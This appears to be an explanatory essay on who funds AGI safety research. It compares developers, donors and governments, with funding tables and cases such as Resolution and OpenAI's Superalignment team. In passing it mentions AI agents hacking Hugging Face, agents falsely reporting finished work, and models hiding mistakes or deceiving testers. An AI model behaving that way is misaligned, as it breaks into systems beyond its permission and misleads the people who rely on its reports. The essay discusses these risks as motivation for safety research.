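# Who should pay for AGI safety research, and can the right incentives be built in?

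## Who pays for AGI safety research, and what each payer wants

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI safety research is meant to prevent such AI, and the advanced systems that lead up to it, from causing large harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. The rest includes testing what a model can do, monitoring it while it works, and interpretability, which means studying what happens inside it. Developers are the companies and other organizations that train the most capable models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

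Developers pay for safety research out of revenue and investors' money, donors pay through foundations and funds, and governments pay through research grants and their own institutes. Donors gave over half a billion dollars in 2025 and may give more than three times as much in 2026. Fortunes made in AI are becoming the largest source of these donations. People who worry about AGI disagree about which of these payers to rely on, and some want a public or charitable body to build AGI.

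### Why the market underpays for it

Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, which gives each person a reason to let others pay. Suppose a piece of safety research costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten developers, all of whom can read it once it is published. The research is worth doing because its total value is 30, but a developer that pays for it alone spends 10 to get 3. If all ten split the bill, each pays 1 and gains 2, but any one of them could drop out and gain 3 while the others pay. The deal can survive up to six dropouts, because the remaining four would each pay 2.5 and still gain 0.5. Three payers would each owe 3.33 for something worth 3, so the research wouldn't happen. At least four developers have to pay, and each would rather be one of the six who don't.

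The example understates how much developers underfund safety research, because it counts only what the research is worth to them. Most of the benefit of avoiding an AI disaster would go to people who own no part of an AI company. The example also overstates the problem in one way, because it ignores that some safety research makes a product better. If the same project improved one developer's model by a further 8, it would be worth 11 to that developer, which would then pay the full cost alone.

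That second case seems to describe much of what developers fund. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Its founders may well care about the public benefit for its own sake. Still, research with no for-profit value is the most likely to be underfunded.

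In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up a joint fund for outside safety research with some philanthropic partners. The fund had a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for charitable projects, reports that the fund announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down. Ten million dollars is very little for companies of this size, though it doesn't include the safety research that each company does and publishes itself.

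### Following one dollar

Finding a willing payer solves only part of the problem, because payers rarely do the research themselves. They face the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want when you cannot fully observe or judge the work. This problem arises at three points between a donation and a safer AI system.

The donor wants a lower chance of disaster. She probably can't tell a good alignment paper from a bad one, so she gives her money to a grantmaker, a person or body that decides which projects receive it. Even in good faith, the grantmaker may favour people he already knows, or prefer one big grant to forty small ones because it takes less work. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor organisation in the field, says its main constraint is staff time. In a September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and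 Biosecurity*, its head of AI grants reported that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, 12 days after the first conversation. That speed may be right if AGI is close, but it also means that fewer people review each grant and the donor has to trust them more. She can easily count the money moved, but Coefficient Giving treats that in the same post as only a proxy for progress.

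The grantmaker then pays a researcher, who knows more about the project than he does. She may drift towards work that is easy to publish, that the grantmaker likes to read, or that will get her a job at a developer. Her results may even help developers make AI more powerful. A medical funder can eventually see whether patients got better, but the real test of a safety method is whether it works on AI more capable than any the researcher could study, and the grantmaker's money will be spent long before anyone knows.

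Last, the result has to reach a developer, which took none of the donor's money and promised nothing. The developer can ignore the finding, or use it mainly to build a stronger model. It also decides what outside researchers get to see. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study about 11 weeks of internal data and interview staff to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D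 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern but one that outsiders can't check. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Donors sometimes fund safety expertise that developers later use. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory it had helped to start. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Donors had paid for this expertise years before OpenAI needed it, but OpenAI still decided whether to use it.

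### The money as it stands

The table shows donors' spending on AI safety as Manifund listed it on 1 November 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Whose money, and what for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna; catastrophic risks, above all from AI |
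| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI; safety of models, biological and cyber defence, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Large donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit; misuse of AI, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors, no money from major AI companies or their staff; work in Asia and Europe |
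| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz; includes efforts to restrict AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others; first round of grants in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors; urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; academic research |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund |

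The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total counts some dollars twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact and BlueDot passes the money on in small grants, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture much. The total also includes money for areas other than AI. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its areas, including animal welfare, and part of the OpenAI Foundation's programme is defence against biological threats. Much of the total is money that funders intend to spend. Longview's figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its grants in this area by November.

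The largest figure in the table, $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, may be too low. It comes from a plan that originally covered all catastrophic risks, but by September the organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), plus over $150 million to biosecurity. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to the same AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, by its own narrower count.

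Even with these caveats, the giving is concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 column and 54% of the 2026 column. Most of its money still comes from one couple, although in 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Developers' spending is harder to estimate in dollars. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter, so its safety budget could plausibly match the largest donor's. Among government programmes, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project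 pools over £27 million from backers that include companies and donors, and the American AI Forge programme offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

Donors also want different things. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the part of the OpenAI Foundation that deals with AI risks, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation exists to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That purpose includes much more than safety research. The foundation's promise to invest at least $1 billion within a year also covers curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack the backing of a majority of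 voters or a market. Judging by the topics that AI Forge funds, governments want ways to understand, control and vouch for AI systems.

### From a few donors to AI shares

Before 2015 a few small donors funded the field; the earliest dated grants in Manifund's database of safety funding are from 2007. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, but the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017. Much of the growth that followed was funded by people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good, and especially by Moskovitz and Tuna. The FTX Future Fund, backed by cryptocurrency wealth, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in roughly half a year before the FTX exchange went bankrupt in November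 2022, and some recipients had to return their grants. The newest money comes from shares in AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when Olson (2026) wrote *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). It is unclear how much of this money will reach safety research. The pledges cover every kind of charity, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's new charitable fund, which is to receive 5% of the company's shares, is meant for other causes because the company does its safety research in-house.

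### Where people disagree

People hold five competing views on what should happen next. Some would leave safety research to the developers, who have the models and the computers and would have to apply the results anyway. Others would rely on donors, who can pay for work that no company has a reason to buy. A third group wants taxpayers to fund it, because the public bears the risk. Supporters of a public project want a body owned by governments or a charity to build AGI, so that safety doesn't depend on persuading a company to listen. Some critics think more research money will not make AI safer, whoever provides it.

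People disagree partly about whether funders influence what researchers study and what they are willing to conclude. They also disagree about whether experts can spend money well on a goal as vague as making AGI go well, or whether paying for results after the fact would work better. The hard question for those who would put a developer under a charitable charter, or create a public developer, is whether its leaders would keep to their purpose once rivals were ahead and large sums were at stake.

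## The case for leaving safety research to the companies that build AI

Some people would leave developers to fund and do safety research themselves. Developers have models that nobody else can use yet, the chips to run large experiments, and the staff who trained the models. They can apply new findings to their next model right away. Their customers also want AI that behaves reliably, so part of the research pays for itself.

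### What developers can do that outsiders can't

Suppose a researcher suspects that one step in training teaches a model to hide its mistakes. To find out, she would train the model twice, with and without that step, and compare the results. If she works at the company developing the model, she can get the training data from the team that used it and run the test on a model that customers won't see for months. If she is right, the team can drop the step. A researcher outside the company usually has to work with a smaller or older model, publish the result, and hope that someone at the company reads it and that the result still holds for the newer model.

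A company can also check on its researchers more easily than a donor can. Its managers can read a researcher's code and talk to her every day, and the company both pays for her work and decides whether to use it. But the managers still can't test her method on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the donor organisation now called Coefficient Giving, for Anthropic in November 2025 after nearly seven years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he wanted to help write the document describing how Claude, Anthropic's model, should behave. He had written about alignment from a distance and wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas into practice, working with the people most likely to do it. He also thinks developers are well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it, and support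 regulation.

Carlsmith takes the objections seriously. Anthropic may speed up the race between developers, and it already employs so many safety researchers that they could fall into groupthink or become reluctant to criticise it. His salary and shares could bias him. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, though he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be. His reasons support having some safety researchers inside developers, but they don't show that only developers should pay for the research. He urges others to consider nonprofits and governments too.

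### Why customers might pay for safety

A business that lets an AI agent edit its code loses money when the agent deletes the wrong file or falsely reports that it has finished, so it will pay more for an agent that does neither. The developer can therefore earn back what it spends on research that makes models follow instructions and admit mistakes. It also learns quickly from customers' complaints what still goes wrong, which is feedback that donors don't get.

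In October 2026, Anthropic gave this overlap as its reason for keeping safety research in-house, along with applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. That reason doesn't cover research with little commercial value, such as work on dangers that would appear only in AI far more capable than anything on sale. Anthropic may well pay for such work anyway, since it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public's interests alongside its shareholders'. But its explanation gives no reason to expect it to pay for enough of this work.

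### What the companies spend

The most useful recent figure is still the 6% of research computing that Anthropic used for safety in one week in July. Research carried out by AI systems took about 12% that week, EconoTimes reported. Converting the 6% into dollars requires a guess about how much of Anthropic's computing goes to research, since much of it serves customers. If half of the nearly $10 billion it spent in the third quarter went to research and the July week was typical, safety computing cost about $300 million that quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, not counting salaries. If research took only a fifth, the figure would be $480 million a year, which is still more than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

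Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year, according to You. A steady 6% share would therefore give its safety researchers about four times as much each year, growth that few donors could match. The other 94% would grow just as fast, though, and much of that goes into making the models more capable.

Staff figures are rougher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems.

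OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date", for use over the next four years. Less than a year later, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. A later *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised by the technology newsletter Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

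Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

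The wording of the promise was also weak. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. It also covered only a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not anything it acquired later. You estimates that OpenAI's computing spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, spending multiplies by 27 in three years, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by giving alignment a fifth of the 2023 amount, which would be less than 1% of the 2026 amount.

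After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a different approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future, more powerful models safe. Testing may be the better way to learn, and it is also the safety work most likely to improve the next product.

Developers have given far less to outside researchers. They contribute to the Frontier Model Forum's small fund, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each of these companies gave to the project.

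### The part of the benefit a company can keep

The main objection to relying on developers is that a profit-seeking company will pay for safety research only if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost. A race between developers reduces that share and raises the cost.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $200 million to society as a whole, mostly because it makes some kind of accident less likely. The developer would bear some of the harm from such accidents, and lowering that risk is worth $8 million to it. The project also makes the developer's model more reliable. With no close rivals, the developer can charge extra for that reliability for a year and earn another $8 million.

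In a race, rivals copy the improvement within three months, so the extra sales bring in only $2 million. The project also uses chips and staff that could have finished the next model sooner, and the delay loses the company $8 million in sales to a rival.

| $ million | No close rivals | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to itself that the developer avoids | 8 | 8 |
| Extra sales from a more reliable model | 8 | 2 |
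| Cost of the research | −10 | −10 |
| Sales lost through delay | 0 | −8 |
| Developer's gain or loss | 6 | −8 |

The developer's share of the $200 million benefit falls from 8% to 5%, and a project that would have earned it $6 million now loses it $8 million. The project is still well worth doing for society. Most of the sales the developer loses through delay are not lost to society, because another company makes those sales instead.

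Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake. Still, there are signs that competition matters. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites people in the industry who say it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its computing figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some of the companies cited what their competitors might do. A pause costs far more than a research project, so these retreats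 don't prove that safety budgets are shrinking, but they do show that companies can back away from a safety promise when keeping it would help a rival.

### How far lawsuits, reputation and laws can help

People who favour leaving the research to developers can reply that a company's share of the benefit can change. If courts made the developer in the example pay for another $10 million of the harm it might cause, the project would earn it $2 million even in a race.

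Lawsuits already give developers a good financial reason to study how their models respond to people in distress. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users died by suicide.

Liability works much less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, a project that lowered its chance by one in ten thousand would be worth $10 billion to the world. But if the developer were worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, its shareholders could lose at most that much, so the project would be worth only $150 million to them as investors. If it cost $200 million, they would be better off without it, however strict the courts were. The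 people who run the company presumably also want to survive, and that may matter more to them than the share price, but then the world is relying on their judgement of the danger rather than on the market.

Concern for reputation can push companies to spend on safety without a court forcing them to. In August 2026, the month after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and introduced safety monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That is a large expense for a company to accept while competing with other developers, though it pays for applying safety methods, not discovering new ones. Anthropic saw no need to pause. Reputation also works best against failures that people can see. Customers notice when an agent breaks into another company,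 but they can't tell whether a developer is ready for a model that would deceive its testers. And a bad reputation doesn't move every developer. The experts who graded xAI found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Laws can help with both problems because they can require work before anyone is harmed and can apply to every developer. If all the rivals in the example had to do the same project, none would lose sales through delay or be able to charge extra for a more reliable model. Each would spend $10 million and avoid $8 million of harm to itself, so the law's net cost to each would be only $2 million. Developers the law doesn't cover could still gain by skipping the work. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* says the company wants developers everywhere to follow safe practices "sustained by industry norms and enforced by regulation", so even a company that keeps its safety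 research in-house doesn't think voluntary effort is enough.

Regulation has had a modest effect so far. As legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, five developers published fuller descriptions of how they manage risk, but the Future of Life Institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the institute's index even though the EU is ahead of most governments in regulating AI.

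A law could also set a minimum share of computing for safety. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers commit 25% of their computing to safety once their models reach a certain score on an index of AI capabilities, with governments applying pressure if necessary. The figure comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of capital costs. Nuclear operators work under strict licensing, so the comparison is better evidence of what regulators can demand than of what companies will volunteer.

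The gains from such a rule could be large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that decides how a developer divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Under the rules Gan tested, fixing safety's share before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. A developer told to spend a quarter of its computing on safety would have a strong incentive to choose that kind of work.

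## The case for funding safety research with donations

Donors don't need to earn a return, so they can pay for projects that are worth a lot to society but would lose money for a developer racing its competitors. They can also fund research whose findings would embarrass a developer, back ideas that will probably fail, and make funding decisions within weeks.

### Work that developers have little reason to buy

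Some useful work has no customers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, publishes data on how fast AI is improving and how much computing it uses. Newspapers and the UK government cite its figures, but there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four years.

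Other work could reduce a developer's sales. If a company's researcher finds that a step in training teaches models to hide their mistakes, her managers have to decide whether to publish a finding that may alarm customers and regulators. A donor has no product to protect, and so doesn't have this reason to withhold the finding.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker launched in December 2023, argued in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that companies may downplay catastrophic risks or overestimate their ability to control them, and that outside researchers may feel freer to say when a company is acting irresponsibly. The fund was asking for donations at the time, so it stood to gain from this argument. Outside researchers also have reasons to hold back criticism, since many need access to a developer's models or hope to work there.

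The fund also argued that companies choose research that suits their strengths, such as testing their largest models for dangerous abilities, and tend to neglect alignment theory and the close study of small models. It added that they hire established researchers but do little to train new ones. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, saying that independent, exploratory research can turn up new directions.

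When the AI Risk Mitigation Fund made its case, the main industry alternative was the Frontier Model Forum's fund, which has since become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own forum has managed the money since then, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

### Backing long shots, quickly

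In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to students connected with Stanford who thought there should be a summer programme in AI safety. It was a side project, and Coefficient Giving says its grants in those years felt highly speculative. The programme became MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calls this approach "hits-based giving". He said in a July 2026 debate, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, that perhaps 1% of the bets produce the value of the whole portfolio. If a donor spends $1 million on each of 100 projects and 99 of them achieve nothing, the money is still well spent if the last one is worth $500 million to society. Venture capitalists work the same way, but they need a winner whose profits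 they can share.

It is hard to tell which speculative grants succeeded. MATS clearly produced researchers, but nobody knows how much safer they have made AI. Coefficient Giving also chose this example itself, and one success doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

Fast funding matters more if AGI is close. If AGI is three years away, a funder that takes a year to decide uses up a third of the time left. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work in August 2026 alone, about as much as it committed in all of 2025. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same money in two years.

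### Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant shows what donations can do and where they fall short. In July 2026, the funder promised $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit launched the month before as Sequent. That is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. His co-founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how AI models learn.

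Developers make a model safer mostly by testing it for bad behaviour and training that behaviour away. This works for the situations they test, but it doesn't explain why the model should behave well in a long, untested real-world task. Resolution calls for reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone trains an AI much more capable than people.

One of Resolution's lines of research is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that false answers are harder to defend than true ones, so that even a judge who knows less than the debaters can reward honesty. Theorists want to prove that, with enough training, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for the neural networks behind modern AI. Resolution therefore plans to prove results under simplifying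 assumptions, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can.

A proof that honest debate is the best strategy would be useless if training never led the models to it. Timaeus's mathematics may help predict where training ends up, which is one reason the two groups joined forces. Resolution says every one of its research bets could fail.

Its founders considered joining a developer and gave two reasons for staying out. First, if they find only obstacles to making AI safe, they can say so more loudly from outside ("We might need to yell"). Second, they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work on the next model draws people away from anything else. They were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this, which gave them an incentive to argue for independence, but Irving has worked inside two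 of these companies and has experienced that pull.

Neither reason favours donors over taxpayers, since several of the founders already had public funding and independence from developers at the UK institute. Donors did offer a great deal of money quickly. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the total, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Neither condition measures whether AI is getting safer. That may be sensible, because mathematical discoveries can't be scheduled, but the donor is still relying heavily on its judgement of the people it funds.

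Much of the money will pay for AI to do research. In October, Resolution published a computer-checked proof of a major theorem it needs to study how neural networks learn. AI agents wrote about 600,000 lines of proof code in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 478*). Ten projects running at that rate all year would cost about $70 million, and much of that would go to the companies that sell the AI.

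Resolution still lacks several advantages that developers have. It can't watch a frontier model being trained, and it doesn't plan any large training runs. Developers may keep their strongest models to themselves for long periods, or refuse to share them with a nonprofit that hasn't spent heavily on security. Resolution pays well above academic salaries but can't match the shares that developers offer. Experienced researchers are scarce, and Resolution admits that it may be hiring people who would otherwise have founded other safety groups.

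Resolution also can't make anyone use its results. It intends to publish most of its work, but it says no theory-minded nonprofit has yet changed how developers train their largest models.

### A few people deciding for everyone

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has argued for more than a decade that large-scale philanthropy is a form of unaccountable power. He wrote in Boston Review that foundations, unlike politicians and companies, answer to neither voters nor customers. The people a foundation funds may see its mistakes, but they have little reason to complain because they want another grant. Taxpayers also help pay for its choices. Reich put the cost of American tax breaks for charitable giving at $53.7 billion in 2011.

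AI safety donors help decide how much danger everyone else lives with, though few of those people know the donors exist. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the donors also get unusually little feedback. The paper describes a movement led by an elite with close ties to its major donors, and cites critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". If the donors and the researchers share a blind spot, it may go unnoticed.

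Reich would still keep foundations, because he thinks their freedom from voters and shareholders lets them run long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. If an experiment works, a government can take it over and give it the democratic approval it lacked.

Alignment research fits this defence fairly well, since a government or developer can ignore a paper it doesn't believe. Lobbying fits it less well, since some safety donors want new laws that would bind everyone. Reich told Berger in their debate that donors come closer to being a "plutocratic force" the more they try to change public policy. Timing is also a problem. Governments took over Andrew Carnegie's public libraries after people had used and liked them, but no one can show voters a working safety method for AGI before AGI exists.

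Berger replied that governments neglect people who can't vote for them. A malaria vaccine mostly helps poor people abroad, who have no say in American elections. AI raises the same problem, since an accident at an American company could harm people in any country. Berger also sees large gifts, much like small ones, as expressions of what the giver thinks is good. Reich answered that this doesn't entitle anyone to a tax subsidy. That seems right, but it is an argument about tax law, and a donor could give up the deduction and keep the same influence.

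Another reply, in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, is that Reich defines accountability too formally. Federal judges aren't elected either, yet public opinion restrains them. Safety donors do face public criticism, for instance in Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, but it is hard to tell how often criticism changes a grant.

Reich's objection is a good reason to have more donors and more openness about their decisions, but a weaker reason to have none, because the decisions would then fall to an even smaller group that includes the heads of the AI companies. Reich urged people with new AI fortunes to consider giving through organisations like Coefficient Giving rather than leave the money in investment accounts. He and Berger already knew each other. Reich once sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Coefficient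 Giving grew out of, and Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving.

### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of expected safety donations in 2026, so it is hard for other donors to make up for its mistakes. It admits that it was slow to respond as more capable AI made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with its own advisers, had already been paying for some of that work.

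Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also decline some grants that its staff think are outstanding, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. The organisation therefore advises other donors, and says it can usually offer them projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next project its main donors would fund. That estimate is part of an appeal for money, but it makes sense that a new donor would find good projects among those the largest donor declines.

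Some nonprofits have spread the risk among several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, raised over $30 million in 2025 and named five principal supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). However, separate funders can share donors. Coefficient Giving is one of FAR.AI's five. Jaan Tallinn funds another and has contributed to a third, the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Moskovitz has also begun giving through funds that Tallinn supports, so a group with three grants may depend on two people.

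Resolution depends entirely on Coefficient Giving for now, although it hopes to find other donors once it has results. That kind of dependence can end badly, as it did for researchers who had to return grants after the FTX exchange collapsed. New donors with AI fortunes could make the field less reliant on the couple who fund Coefficient Giving. Berger, of Coefficient Giving, expects well under half of these donors to follow its advice.

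### Small sums beside company budgets

The whole grant to Resolution would have covered about a day and a half of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Donors can't pay for research that requires training a frontier model several times, so developers or governments will have to pay for it if it is funded at all.

For safety alone, donors together expect to give more in 2026 than Anthropic probably spends in a year on safety computing. Theory, small experiments and independent checks on developers also cost much less than training a large model, so an auditor doesn't need a budget as big as the developer's.

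Donors could give much more. Philanthropists spent about $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, and Coefficient Giving estimates that this was around 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. Berger thinks that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic may hold about $400 billion between them, and that it's not crazy to assume they will give away 10% a year, or $40 billion. Reich pointed out that in earlier booms the wealthy gave closer to 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, donations from the $400 billion would total $6 billion a year, spread across all kinds of charity.

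### Whether donations let others off paying

If donors pay for safety research, companies and governments may decide that they don't have to. Economists call this crowding out. In the simplest theory, people care only about the total spent on a cause, so for each dollar one source gives, another gives a dollar less. Real donors also enjoy giving and care about their reputations, which weakens the effect. A large grant can even attract more money by convincing others that a charity is good.

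Most of the research is about whether government money displaces donations, and the results conflict. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne studied more than 8,000 charities and found that donations fell by about 72% of the value of a government grant, so a charity that won $100 ended up only about $28 better off. Most of the loss came from charities doing less fundraising after winning grants, rather than from donors losing interest. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2012) used nonprofits' tax returns and found that government grants attracted donations, especially to young charities that donors knew little about.

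*Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 countries and found no link between how much a government spent on a field of welfare and how much people gave to it. The closest evidence on research funding comes from *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price, 2023), which examined every private gift to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the US National Science Foundation brought the university more donations, but smaller ones.

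With safety donations, the worry is instead that private money will displace public money. Heutel also looked for that effect and found no evidence of it. This is only mildly reassuring, because Heutel studied ordinary charities, and in AGI safety a few donors may outspend some governments. Governments have also sometimes built on work that donors started. Redwood Research used donations to pioneer AI control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is trying to. The UK AI Security Institute now works on control as well.

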